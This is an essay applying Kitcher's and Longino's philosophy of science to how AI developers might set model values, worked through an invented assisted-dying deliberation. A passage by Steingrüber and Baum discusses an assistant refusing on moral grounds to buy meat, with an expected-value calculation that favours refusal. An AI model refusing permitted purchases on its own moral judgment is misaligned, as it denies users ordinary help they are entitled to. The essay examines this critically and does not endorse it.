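- Developers could use principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Protection from violence has wide support but settles few questions, while rights to goods such as health care would guide an AI system further and have less support. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness. However, companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America were barely represented.
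- They could ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects such people to want safety and probably human control, and perhaps to insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.
- They could add up people's views or hold votes and discussions. Adding up views runs into the paradoxes of social choice and can ignore how benefits are distributed.

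Kitcher also built on Rawls, as *COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) recounts, but his participants know who they are. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, even a selfish person has reason to protect the dying and the devout, because they might turn out to be one of them. Kitcher's participants have to care about those people without that incentive. But they can learn from a devout participant how much a rule would hurt, which is difficult behind the veil, where people don't know their own beliefs.

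Neither approach is neutral. Gabriel's approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, so someone who thinks clergy should rule will not find the process fair.

### What each part of the ideal becomes

The options are lines of inquiry in research and ways for a model to behave in AI development. Each behavior should be described precisely enough that people can picture its consequences and engineers can train for it. "Be caring" is too vague to be an option. The description should also specify who may override the behavior, because a default that any user can switch off is a much smaller imposition than a fixed rule.

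In 2011, Kitcher called for a conversation "embodying all human points of view". For an AI system, these include the views of users, people who never use it but live with its effects, and people not yet born. Even imagining all of humanity represented for every paragraph of a model specification would be absurd. The narrower scope of *Moral Progress*, which covers everyone with a stake in a particular situation, suits most rules better.

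The tutors need to explain what the model can do, how often it fails, and how each policy would affect different people. Engineers know only some of this, so if a policy concerns illness, nurses and patients need to teach as well. Mutual engagement applies almost unchanged, since participants can respect one another's wishes without sharing the beliefs behind them.

The biggest difference between applying the ideal to research funding and applying it to AI values is in what the decision produces. A research council sets a budget and the money is spent accordingly, whereas an AI developer writes a specification that training follows imperfectly. If the standard is whether the result matches what the ideal deliberation would endorse, it should apply to the model's actual behaviour, so a company with an admirable specification but a badly trained model would fail to meet it.

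### An invented case: a question about assisted dying

Everything in this example is invented, including the facts that the tutors present. A user asks an assistant for its own view on assisted dying and, when it hedges, presses again. The developer has four possible policies:

- **Decline:** the assistant takes no side and offers help with something else.
- **Both sides:** it gives no verdict but sets out the strongest arguments for and against.
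- **Own view:** it tells the user which way it leans and why, with the best objection.
- **Ask first:** it asks what prompted the question and fits its help to the reply, without giving a verdict.

Five representatives rank the policies from best to worst, at three points:

| Representative | Before tutoring | After tutoring | After mutual engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with motor neurone disease | Own view, Both sides, Ask first, Decline | Both sides, Own view, Ask first, Decline | Both sides, Ask first, Own view, Decline |
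| Disability campaigner | Decline, Ask first, Both sides, Own view | Ask first, Decline, Both sides, Own view | Ask first, Decline, Both sides, Own view |
| Hospice nurse | Decline, Ask first, Both sides, Own view | Ask first, Both sides, Decline, Own view | Ask first, Decline, Both sides, Own view |
| Imam | Decline, Both sides, Ask first, Own view | Both sides, Decline, Ask first, Own view | Both sides, Ask first, Decline, Own view |
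| Politics student | Own view, Both sides, Decline, Ask first | Own view, Both sides, Decline, Ask first | Both sides, Ask first, Own view, Decline |

Before tutoring, three of the five put Decline first, and an opinion poll would have recorded only these initial rankings. The campaigner and the nurse fear that a machine will talk someone into dying, and the imam expects its opinions to be secular. Of the other two, the patient is tired of evasions and the student wants an argument.

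The tutors then report that the model's leaning flips when testers reword the question. The patient wanted a frank opinion, and this one seems close to arbitrary, so he moves Own view to second. The tutors also report that many users who are refused go to anonymous forums, some of which encourage suicide, so the campaigner and the nurse switch from Decline to Ask first. The imam learns that the developer can require Both sides to include religious arguments in a form believers would recognise. The student, who thinks an unstable opinion is still fun to argue with, keeps the same ranking.

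Next they listen to one another. Nobody changes their mind about assisted dying itself, but several change how they rank the options. The campaigner describes how a tidy list of reasons to die reads to somebody who already feels like a burden, and the nurse, who has met such patients, ranks Both sides lower. The patient describes being refused, and the imam ranks Decline lower. The student gives up on Own view because the campaigner, the nurse and the imam all dread it. The student, the imam and the patient raise Ask first to second place for the sake of people in despair, but they still prefer Both sides because they dislike having to explain themselves to software before it will help.

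They have not reached consensus, so they vote. Three of the five rank "Both sides" first, so it beats every other option head to head. But under a Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, "Ask first" wins with 12 points, ahead of "Both sides" with 11, "Decline" with 5 and "Own view" with 2.

Of the two rules, the Borda count seems closer to the spirit of mutual engagement, because it takes into account how far down the losing side places the winner. Its serious weakness is that whoever draws up the list of policies could decide the result. If Decline, which nobody now puts first, is removed and the votes are recounted with two points for a first place and one for a second, the policy Both sides then wins by 8 to 7.

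The example follows the 2001 procedure, which accepts people's starting preferences without correcting them. Under ideal endorsement, the tutors would first have to correct the imam's belief that God forbids assisted dying. A company with religious users would find that very hard to defend. In Gabriel's approach, participants keep their religious reasons and need only agree on the rule.

### Where the comparison with science breaks down

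The best-informed tutors work for the developer, and they could change the result without lying. Suppose that in the invented case they had said nothing about the forums. The campaigner and the nurse would have kept Decline as their first choice and Ask first as their second. If everyone else had voted as before, Both sides would have won the Borda count by 11 points to 10.

Drug companies have long helped to educate the doctors who prescribe their products. Reiss and Kitcher report that American companies spend billions of dollars a year supporting doctors' continuing education and medical meetings, which are often promotional. In one survey, 94% of doctors had received some benefit from the industry, and 35% had been reimbursed for attending meetings. Between 1991 and 1998, the share of drug trials run by universities and other publicly funded centres fell from 80% to 40%, and they cite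 considerable evidence that this shift affected how trials were designed, analysed and published. Outside scientists can run another trial of a drug, but independent tutors would need access to an AI developer's records to see what its users typed after a refusal.

One model also serves many societies. Assisted dying is legal in Canada and the Netherlands but a crime in many other countries. Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of each society, but gives three reasons why this approach is limited: some local practices are oppressive, decent groups with different values still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide by territory as the internet. The last reason looks weaker now that OpenAI's rules can vary with the product and the user's age. The other two still hold, and they favour the worldwide deliberation that Kitcher adopted in 2011. But a worldwide vote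 could let a few populous countries decide what a dying person in a small country may discuss with an AI.

Because a model can vary its behaviour, the representatives might not need to settle on a single answer. Money that a research council spends on malaria is no longer available for cancer, but an assistant can debate with the student and ask the patient a gentle question at almost no extra cost. The representatives could then deliberate about the default, which settings users may change, and whether a parent, an employer or a government may change them on someone's behalf. This flexibility is an advantage over science, and it should make value-setting much less contentious. It does little for the campaigner, who worries about what the assistant tells other people, because the settings on her account don't affect theirs. Variation can also lead the model to tell each user what they already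 believe, which OpenAI's Spec rules out by forbidding the model to guess which side a user would like to hear.

The last difference is that an AI developer can keep its deliberations private. Critics of medical research could work out the shortfall in malaria research because somebody had published what the world spent on it. UC San Diego quotes Karthik Ganapathy, an author of the Leiden Declaration, as saying that subcommunities of mathematicians settle the direction of research over years of thought, and that there is a "stark imbalance of power" between them and AI companies. Mathematicians can at least read each other's papers. A developer may publish its specification but withhold the drafts it rejected, its instructions to raters and its data on users, and it may claim the model as its property. An outsider reading a published rule on assisted dying could check whether the model followed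 it, but could not find out whether anyone had mentioned the forums.

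## Arguments over whether a hypothetical deliberation can justify or guide

The five representatives who voted on assisted dying are fictional, and Kitcher himself says the full deliberation will never take place. A developer might still defend a policy by claiming that informed people would have chosen it. If that were true, the people affected might have a reason to accept the policy, and a developer that could work out such verdicts in advance would know what to train its models to do. Critics of well-ordered science argue that an imagined decision has no authority over real people, and that nobody can find out what that decision would be.

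### What an imagined vote leaves out

Kitcher was modest about his argument. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book, he wrote that it would be folly to pretend he had given convincing reasons to prefer his proposal to similar ones. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to measure objectively what is good for a whole society.
2. The societies under discussion already honour democratic ideals.
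3. Therefore the research agenda should match what their citizens would decide in an ideal democratic discussion.

Keren objects that the conclusion does not follow even if the premises are true. People can value democracy and still want other methods for some decisions, just as they can value truth without wanting scientists to collect every truth. Whether democracy should extend to the research agenda depends on why it is valuable, and most of the usual reasons apply only to votes that people actually cast. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that taking part in politics improves citizens' characters, but a hypothetical vote does not have that effect. People also do not govern themselves when someone else works out what they would have decided.

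Another common answer is that democracies make better decisions. The best-known argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. A majority of three voters will then be right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the larger group will be right about 2% of the time. An imagined electorate can be as large and competent as we like, so it would almost never be wrong. But Keren points out that we are bad at predicting what it would choose, so its reliability doesn't help us. If we could get all the benefits of democracy by consulting an imaginary electorate, that would be a strong argument against holding real elections.

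These objections apply equally to AI. A company that correctly guessed what informed people would want might make a good product, but its users would have no practice in deciding and no way to remove the people who guessed. Kitcher's 2001 argument also covers only democratic societies, so it cannot settle how a chatbot should treat users in an autocracy.

Even when people actually vote on an AI system's values, the argument that voting leads to better decisions is uncertain. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that a developer could apply the jury theorem to a panel of ethicists instead of the public. The theorem also requires a correct answer, whereas people often want to consult the public because they doubt that moral questions have one. A simpler argument is that people know better than experts what is good for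 them. Steingrüber and Baum think its defenders still have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Kitcher's tutoring would address the cases caused by ignorance.

By 2011 Kitcher had a different argument, which does not depend on anyone's existing commitment to democracy. If ideal deliberation settles ethical questions, and the proper aims of science are an ethical question, then ideal deliberation settles what those aims are. Keren replies that the deliberators might endorse a general principle that gives the decision to others. Under utilitarianism, for instance, those who pay for research might get extra say if that encouraged them to pay for more of it.

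This reply is less damaging than it looks, because well-informed deliberators would know what their principle implied and could choose the agenda accordingly. But it suggests that the ideal would be better used in AI if the deliberators decided who should make each kind of rule instead of making every rule themselves. For example, they might let users decide about desserts but require outside approval for any rule that users cannot override.

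### The comparison with an unconscious patient

Doctors often act on a decision that nobody has made. If a patient is unconscious, the usual standard in medical ethics is to do what she would have chosen. Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, examines an attempt to extend this standard to whole societies. He finds it in the work of James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, and thinks Kitcher relies on a similar idea:

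1. When a patient cannot decide, doctors should follow the decision she would have made if informed and competent, even if it is not the best one for her.
2. On many questions that involve science, the public cannot make an informed decision.
3. Therefore policy on those questions should follow the decision that an informed public would have made.

Keren accepts the standard for patients. If doctors know that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give one, even to save her life. Withholding it sacrifices her interests to her own values, but a society that follows its hypothetical majority to a poor decision sacrifices some people's interests to other people's values. The same would happen if an informed majority wanted chatbots to argue freely about assisted dying, because people in despair would bear most of the risk.

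A group may also have no coherent set of values to follow. Suppose three people consider the user who once asked for help to stop gambling and now orders a midnight deposit:

| | The earlier request still counts | If it still counts, the assistant should refuse | The assistant should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

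Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is a practical problem for anyone who writes a model specification, because these documents contain both general principles and rulings on examples. The assistant would refuse the deposit if this group voted on the principles, but not if it voted on the example.

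Keren also doubts that a hypothetical decision expresses anything a society is now committed to. A family can infer what a patient would want from beliefs she has held for years, but deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so its outcome may not reflect what the public believes now. In the invented case, the politics student gave up on hearing the chatbot's own view after the disability campaigner described her fears, but most students have never heard her. Keren cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If I would have agreed to a deal under other conditions, that may be evidence that the deal is fair, but it doesn't oblige me to keep it.

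Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the best reply to Dworkin's remark. He compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion. One would have agreed to it, and the other would have refused because of her religion. Neither has actually consented or refused, but the difference between them seems to matter morally.

Enoch also answers the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. On this view, the first patient would have consented because she wants to live, so her wish to live is what justifies the transfusion. He replies that her particular reason may not matter. She might have agreed because she feared death or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and in either case a doctor only needs to know that she would have agreed. He compares this with solubility, which several molecular structures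 can produce. A biologist can often explain what happens in a cell by the solubility alone.

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can protect people from treatment alien to their deepest commitments, but cannot give them what he calls sovereignty, roughly the final say over their own lives.

His distinction suits personal AI assistants well. An assistant ordering dinner for a vegetarian it cannot reach has good reason to avoid meat, even if she has given no instructions. Once she is available, it should ask her instead of relying on its prediction, in line with OpenAI's Spec. A developer could use the same reasoning to avoid rules, such as a ban on religious arguments, that offend the deep commitments of whole groups. But the more the imagined tutoring and discussion change people's wishes, the less those wishes reflect commitments that real people hold. This reasoning also would not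 entitle the developer to claim that the public had authorised its choices.

### A developer's property and other people's stakes

Keren thinks equality is the most promising basis for Kitcher's ideal, because the deliberation gives the poor and the powerless a hearing. He nevertheless argues that no plausible principle of equality requires science to match the outcome of an imagined vote. His clearest argument concerns property:

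1. People's equal rights include a right to property.
2. Within limits, owners may decide how to use what they own.
3. Some owners will spend their money and time on research that an ideal vote would not choose.
4. Therefore a society that respects equal rights need not have the research agenda that an ideal vote would choose.

An amateur astronomer who buys a telescope doesn't need permission from people with malaria. An AI developer could argue the same about its model. It paid for the computers and the engineers, it owns the result, and people who dislike the model's values are free to use another. Steingrüber and Baum give this argument some support with the example of an assistant that refuses on moral grounds to buy meat. Its users can easily buy meat elsewhere, so the refusal doesn't coerce them, just as a supermarket doesn't coerce its customers by selling only vegan food, nor a bowling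 club its members by having a strict dress code.

The argument establishes less than a developer might want, because having the right to make a decision does not make the decision a good one. A man who gambles away his inheritance may be within his rights and still be acting foolishly. Kitcher offers a standard for judging research agendas, so he could concede the developer's right to choose and still criticise its choice. But if he concedes that right, the ideal alone would not justify a government in imposing the deliberators' choice on the company.

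The right also has limits, as Keren's wording allows, and AI may exceed them in two ways. Steingrüber and Baum say the case changes if people need a particular assistant to shop, either because the law requires it or because everyone else uses it. Their freedom to go elsewhere is then worth very little. Competition also doesn't help people who never chose the product.

Keren also argues against giving everyone an equal say by considering truths that are worth knowing but have no foreseeable use. Which of these truths scientists pursue matters most to the people who devote their lives to them, so a utilitarian would give those people more say. Fields medallists, for example, would have more say than the general public over which theorems to prove. But if influence should depend on how much a decision affects someone's life, a company's employees have no special claim to decide how its model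 talks about dying, and patients and their families have a much better one.

### Whether democratic control can justify what a model refuses to do

Steingrüber and Baum consider why a developer should let the public decide. Like Gabriel, they start from reasonable disagreement about morality, which prevents a developer from proving its rules correct. Supporters of democratic control hope to defend those rules politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

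Without some such defence, the developer might be coercing its users. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish coercion, which restricts what people can do, from authority, which gives them duties. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed gives its passenger no orders. It simply prevents her from going faster, and the people who chose the limit are the ones restricting her. To show that this kind of worry favours public control over control by experts, its supporters must establish four claims:

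- **A model's rules can coerce its users.** This depends on whether people have real alternatives.
- **The coercion would be unjustified.** Supporters have to be confident that coercion is wrong while stressing how uncertain morality is. They can reasonably answer that people are surer about coercion than about, say, eating meat.
- **A democratic decision would justify it.** Any procedure already assumes some values, such as giving everyone an equal vote, and people may reject those too. If the procedure relies only on what everybody accepts, it may produce rules too weak to guide a model.
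- **Experts could not avoid or justify the coercion themselves.** They might avoid it by making sure that people can always choose among AI systems with different values.

Experts might also try to justify their rules with a method designed for moral uncertainty. One such method scores each option under every moral view, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is correct, and adds the results. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that eating meat is harmless and a 20% chance that it is gravely wrong. Letting its assistant buy a steak scores 10 on the first view and −30 on the second. Refusing scores 6 on both.

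Buying: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

Refusing: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6

The assistant would therefore refuse to buy meat even though its developer thought meat was probably fine. A customer could fairly ask who chose the −30. The method makes the developer's reasoning explicit, but it turns the moral disagreement into a disagreement about the numbers.

Steingrüber and Baum expect that the best approach will often combine expert judgment, public input, and safeguards against monopoly. Kitcher's imagined deliberation cannot supply the political justification they discuss, because nobody affected has actually had a say. It also worsens the problem of assumed values, because ideal endorsement already assumes equal opportunity.

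### Why the verdict is hard to know

A hypothetical verdict with no authority could still be useful as advice. Larroulet Philippi argues that it cannot serve even this purpose:

1. Kitcher's ideal is the answer that the deliberation would give, so actually deliberating is not enough to achieve it.
2. Nobody can steer by an answer they do not know.
3. Nobody can work out this answer by reasoning or discover it by experiment.
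4. Therefore the ideal cannot guide research policy.

Because Kitcher's ideal is an answer and not a procedure, it resembles Rawls's theory of justice, in which an imaginary choice yields principles that people can apply without repeating the choice. But Rawls made his imaginary choice simple enough to analyse. The table compares it with Kitcher's, and with a single rule for an AI model under the narrower scope of *Moral Progress*:

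| | Rawls's choice | Kitcher's research agenda | One rule for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People who do not know who they are | Every perspective in the world, including those of people not yet born | Everyone with a stake in the situation |
| What they want | The same list of basic goods | Whatever they want after tutoring and discussion | Whatever they want after tutoring and discussion |
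| What they choose from | A short list of principles | All possible projects, and how much to spend on each | A few described behaviours |

Even Rawls's simplified problem has no agreed solution. Larroulet Philippi cites a 2018 paper on the continuing dispute over whether people behind the veil of ignorance would choose one of Rawls's principles. Kitcher admitted that his own deliberators' verdicts are often hard to predict. He confidently predicted only that they would endorse the fair-share principle, but nothing in the ideal favours that principle over its rivals.

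Larroulet Philippi also rejects running the deliberation on a small scale and observing the result. No real group can represent every interest in the world, understand all the available lines of research and devote itself to fulfilling its members' wishes. Group loyalty adds to the difficulty. Hilligardt and Wilholt report in *Science and Democracy* that nearly all liberal Democrats in the United States believe that global warming is real, compared with less than half of conservative Republicans. They add that well-informed people also think along group lines. Anyone who predicts what informed people would conclude may therefore overestimate how much information would change their minds.

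This argument is weaker for AI, because a rule about a cake order has three options, while a research agenda has billions. But the deliberators' wishes are still hard to predict, and small details can decide the result. In the invented case about assisted dying, the winner changed when the tutors left out one fact, and again when an option that nobody had ranked first was removed. This doesn't settle whether AI systems could predict such verdicts more reliably than people do.

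It is often easier to know what the deliberators would reject than what they would choose. By the end of the invented discussion, none of the five representatives ranked Decline or Own view first, and both options did badly in the Borda count. A developer could be fairly confident that neither would win, even without knowing whether the winner would be Both sides or Ask first.

### Improving things without knowing what would be perfect

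Kitcher defends his ideal by arguing that attempts at reform will be "leaps in the dark" unless we have some understanding of where we want to go. Larroulet Philippi answers with an argument from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who says we can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would be. For example, people can see that reducing discrimination against women makes a society more just even if they have no idea what a perfectly just society would look like.

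Sen adds that knowing the ideal may not help us compare imperfect options. Suppose the perfect chatbot would never make mistakes and would always be honest. One real chatbot seldom makes mistakes but hides them, and another makes more but admits them. We cannot tell from the description of the perfect chatbot which of the real ones is better.

Kitcher's own writing supports Sen. In *Organizing Inquiry* he recalls the afternoon when the family dog, Bertie, escaped through an open gate a few hours before the coyotes became active. Four people set out to look for him, and he usually walked along one of two routes. They didn't know the best way to divide up, but they could tell that it would be a bad idea for all four to stay together. (They found Bertie before dusk.)

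Kitcher makes a similar point with chemists looking for the structure of a molecule. One method has a probability p₁ of succeeding and the other a smaller probability p₂, and at most one of them can work. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is p₁. If at least one chemist tries the other, the chance rises to p₁ + p₂, so dividing the work is better whatever the probabilities are. In a more realistic version, each method's chances improve as more people use it, and the best division is harder to find. Kitcher suggests that it is more useful to begin studying how to organise research by asking how it could go badly wrong than by looking for the best arrangement.

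However, Bertie's family all wanted the same thing, unlike people who disagree about values. Larroulet Philippi notes that the critics of ideal theory accept that reformers need standards such as freedom and equality, and deny only that reformers need a detailed description of a perfect society. In AI, some comparisons are easy on almost any standard. For instance, it is better for a chatbot to tell a frightened patient the truth about its error rate than to lie. But the nurse and the imam, who both wanted to help people in despair, still disagreed about whether the chatbot should ask a question first or set out both sides. It would be useful to know what an ideal deliberation would conclude in such cases, but they are also where its conclusion is hardest to predict.

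### What the ideal can still do

If only the outcome matters, a developer could claim to meet Kitcher's standard without consulting anyone. Brown traces this problem to a tension in Kitcher's view. Kitcher takes from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that democracy is more than votes and elections. Yet he measures science against a conversation that cannot take place, and seems content to let an elite decide as long as its choices come close to the ideal ones. Dewey would have preferred real participation even if it led to different conclusions. Brown doesn't think Kitcher contradicts himself, but says the tension leaves it unclear how much Kitcher wants the public to take part. Kitcher's later praise for France's climate convention makes his sympathies clearer, but doesn't settle whether participation has any value apart from its results.

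Idealising the participants can also hide problems that real participation would expose. Hilligardt and Wilholt think philosophers of science should take more seriously two such criticisms of liberal theories of democracy. Charles Mills argued that assuming perfectly rational and disinterested people leaves out the facts that explain injustice. Chantal Mouffe argued that a supposedly neutral agreement about what is reasonable excludes those who do not share it. Her criticism applies to the way ideal endorsement excludes religious reasons.

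Keren proposes a smaller role for the ideal. If we have reason to think informed and considerate people would reject a policy, we should check whether we have ignored someone's interests or given our own too much weight. He also suggests a way to learn why experts and the public disagree. Suppose a developer's staff want their chatbot to share its moral opinions and most of the public do not. If members of the public come to agree with the staff after learning how the chatbot works, ignorance probably explains much of the disagreement. If they still disagree, the staff should suspect that their own interests or values explain it. This comparison is useful even if nobody has a duty to follow the informed view, but it requires evidence of what informed people think, not just a company's guess.

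Keren warns against treating the view people would hold if informed as a substitute for actually informing them. If policy only had to match that view, it would not matter how misinformed people were. An AI company could then leave its users ignorant of how its model works, as long as it served the wishes they would have if informed.

Irzık and Kurtulmus accept much of the criticism of Kitcher's ideal but think his work can help explain when the public should trust scientists. They distinguish two kinds of trust. Basic trust is well placed when scientists honestly report the results of reliable research and people have good reason to believe that they do. Enhanced trust also requires that, in matters that affect public welfare, scientists weigh the risks of error as the public would and people have good reason to believe that they do. For example, if a competent adviser who enjoys taking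 risks tells a cautious investor to put all her money into a company, she might sensibly invest some of it. She can sensibly invest it all if the same advice comes from an equally competent adviser who shares her caution.

Users need both kinds of trust in a chatbot that answers medical questions. A user may believe the developer's published error rates and still not know whether the chatbot is as cautious as she would be in deciding whether to send someone with chest pain to hospital. Kitcher's ideal transparency would require her to understand and accept the methods behind every such judgment, which Irzık and Kurtulmus consider impossible. They would let her rely on evidence that is easier to assess, such as the experts' qualifications, record of honesty and conflicts of interest. A developer that vouches for the values of its own product has a conflict of interest, so she has reason to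 doubt it.

They also suggest looking at who the experts are, since a group drawn from every part of society is more likely to share the public's values. But its members need real influence. Between 1932 and 1972, the researchers who ran the Tuskegee study left about 400 Black men with syphilis untreated and lied to them about their illness. Several Black medical professionals worked on the study but had very little power over it. An AI developer could likewise recruit a diverse panel of advisers and give them very little power over the model.

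## Contextual empiricism: judging the actual process of criticism

Advisers with no power over a model would also fail the standard that the Stanford philosopher Helen Longino has defended since 1990. Her view, contextual empiricism, is that objectivity comes from a community's open criticism. Applying her standard means looking at how people actually argue and whether they change their minds, rather than working out how an imaginary discussion would end.

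### Why evidence depends on assumptions

A doctor who sees red bumps on a child's arm may take them as evidence of measles. They are evidence only because the doctor already has beliefs about what measles looks like. Longino calls such beliefs background assumptions. Without them, scientists cannot use data to choose a hypothesis, because hypotheses are usually about things that are not in the data, such as a virus. Philosophers call this gap between data and hypotheses underdetermination.

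Not all assumptions are as well tested as the doctor's. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, considers researchers who find that a hormone and a kind of behaviour tend to occur together. To treat this as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour, they must assume that hormones control such processes and are not merely by-products of them. A researcher who already thinks men are aggressive by nature may find that assumption too obvious to mention. Social values can therefore influence a conclusion even when nobody has faked a result or made a logical error.

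AI developers face the same problem. Suppose a company finds that users usually leave within a minute when its assistant refuses to discuss assisted dying. An engineer who assumes that distressed people keep typing will conclude that the refusals do no harm, while a nurse who assumes that distressed people give up will conclude that they do. More records of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

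People rarely notice their own assumptions, so Longino relies on criticism from others who do not share them. In De Toffoli's *Conversation with Helen Longino* (2025), she named criticism from different points of view as her most important idea, provided that people take it up and respond to it. An assumption that survives such criticism no longer depends on one person's preferences, although later critics may still overturn it.

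### The four norms

Longino proposes four norms for a community whose criticism is to be effective:

- **Recognised venues for criticism.** An AI developer would need to provide or support public places where people could challenge its rules, its training methods and its evidence.
- **Uptake of criticism.** The developer would have to answer serious objections and change its rules or its claims when it had no good answer.
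- **Shared public standards.** The developer would have to publish the aims and criteria by which it judges a rule, and let critics dispute those as well.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** The developer would have to take a nurse's objection as seriously as an engineer's, unless the nurse stopped responding to criticism.

The last norm is the most controversial. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) explains that under this norm, every perspective starts with the capacity to contribute, but people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage.

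A community can show uptake of a criticism and still reject it. Longino says it must abandon an assumption only if the assumption conflicts with data the community accepts or with its other commitments. If critics show only that the assumption lacks firm support, the community can keep it but should become less confident in it. This makes uptake hard to check, because a company that has carefully rejected an objection may look just like one that never read it. Published answers to objections would help outsiders tell them apart.

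Longino designed these norms for claims to knowledge, not for rules such as one about ordering cakes. But she counts a community's aims and ethical guidelines among its public standards, which she also wants people to criticise, so applying the norms to setting values does not stretch them very far. The main loss is the check that data provide, since no test can show that a rule about promises to oneself is wrong in the way a blood test can show that a diagnosis of measles was wrong.

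A community can also follow all four norms and still miss an assumption that every member shares. Lively debate may even make members more confident in the assumption, since it seems to survive every challenge. Longino therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which requires a claim to survive criticism from every perspective within the community, from broad justification, which adds every perspective outside it. OpenAI lets any employee comment on its Model Spec, but their comments can provide only narrow justification. Nobody can fully achieve broad justification, because some critics are too far away and others have not been born, so Longino's standard contains an ideal as unreachable as Kitcher's.

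A developer might try to get outside criticism with little effort by asking language models for it. Longino told De Toffoli that she could imagine AI systems correcting each other's mistakes, but had no idea how to build one that would bring different perspectives into conversation. Criticism from a model that a company has trained on its own specification seems especially likely to rest on the company's assumptions.

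### How the two standards differ

| | Kitcher's well-ordered science | Longino's contextual empiricism |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or actual? | An imagined deliberation | Criticism that people actually make and answer |
| Endpoint or process? | The verdict the deliberation would reach | A continuing process in which every conclusion is provisional |
| Agenda or reasoning? | Mainly which questions to pursue and how to use the results | Mainly how people get from evidence to conclusions |
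| Who takes part? | Informed representatives of everyone affected, including future people | Members of the community and, ideally, critics from outside it |
| What counts as failure? | A choice that differs from the ideal verdict | Criticism that people cannot make, or that the community ignores |

The contrast between Kitcher's focus on the research agenda and Longino's focus on reasoning was sharpest in 2001. In *Science and the Common Good*, her 2002 review of Kitcher's book, Longino pointed out that he put the agenda and applications of research under public control, but not its methods, and she expected some readers to feel that he had not gone far enough. If values also enter research through background assumptions, the public could choose the questions and still get answers shaped by values it had never examined. Kitcher narrowed this gap in 2011 by extending his account to the certification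 of results.

### The 2002 exchange and the dispute over pluralism

Kitcher reviewed Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge* in the same year, and each also published a reply. They had clashed before. Longino told De Toffoli about a conference session in the early 1990s at which Kitcher, who later became a friend, seemed to be giving her "lessons in logic".

Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, praised Longino's central proposal and agreed that he had been wrong to suppose that science aims at a single complete account of nature. He rejected her charge that he treated social influences as opposed to reason, since he had argued at length that such influences need not distort science. He found her account of a democratic scientific community very sketchy. He wrote that she recognised that letting uninformed people vote on scientific questions would be a disaster, but did not explain how she would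 avoid it.

Kitcher and Longino disagreed mainly about pluralism, the view that science may need several partial accounts of the same thing. Both compare scientific theories to maps. A street map and a rainfall map of the same city leave out different things, and both can be accurate. Longino wanted to go further, and in a passage that Kitcher quotes, she described a "more radical" pluralism in which overlapping accounts could each meet a suitable standard and still be inconsistent with each other.

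Kitcher accepted that the theories scientists hold at any one time probably conflict, but insisted that all the correct ones must be consistent with each other. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, electrons jumped between shells, which contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Scientists typically treat such a conflict as a reason to do more research. Kitcher thought Longino's biological examples were no threat to this view, because an ant colony can resemble an organism in some respects and a collection of organisms in others. He challenged her to give a clear case where his pluralism did not go far enough.

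Longino's later work on human behaviour offers a candidate. Researchers who want to isolate the effects of genes hold the environment constant, and so learn nothing about the environment's effects. Researchers who study families and social conditions have the opposite limitation. Longino argues that the two groups divide up the possible causes so differently that it makes no sense to ask whose account fits the data better. Each finds regularities the other cannot, and she sees no reason to expect anyone to merge the accounts.

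Kitcher could accept nearly all of this, because accounts that nobody can merge do not have to contradict each other. He would have more trouble when scientists use models that make conflicting assumptions about the same phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes a continuing dispute over such models. Some philosophers think the conflict between them will be permanent because the world is too complex or disorderly for a single account, while others trace it to scientists' differing interests.

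Longino's norms apply whether the world needs one account or many, which she thinks nobody can know in advance. Even if only one account is correct, people have no reason to believe it until they have tested it against the alternatives, and people with different values are likely to develop some of those. Longino says a commitment to equality would be a good reason to explore other explanations of racial differences in IQ scores even if a hereditary explanation met all the usual standards of behaviour genetics. One such alternative is the psychologist Claude Steele's theory that anxiety about performance lowers some people's scores.

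The dispute matters less for AI values, because Kitcher already accepts that different moral traditions may keep improving without converging. He and Longino could both allow two developers to publish different rules about promises to oneself, if each set of rules stood up to criticism. But when a user asks for a cake, the assistant still has to decide what to do. Longino sees the same difficulty in storing nuclear waste. Engineers have to decide how strong a container is, but acting on a single estimate too early could be catastrophic.

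### The assisted-dying case under each standard

By Kitcher's standard, the developer in the invented case should adopt Both sides or Ask first, depending on the voting rule. Any of the four policies could be acceptable by Longino's standard, depending on how the developer arrived at the policy and treats objections now.

The tutors in that case happened to know about the suicide forums. Under contextual empiricism, the developer could not rely on such luck. Someone who knew about the forums would need a way to tell the developer, and the developer would have to respond. Critics could also challenge the list of policies, which affected the result. But criticism alone would not select a policy, because the imam and the nurse could answer each other's objections for years and still disagree about which policy was best.

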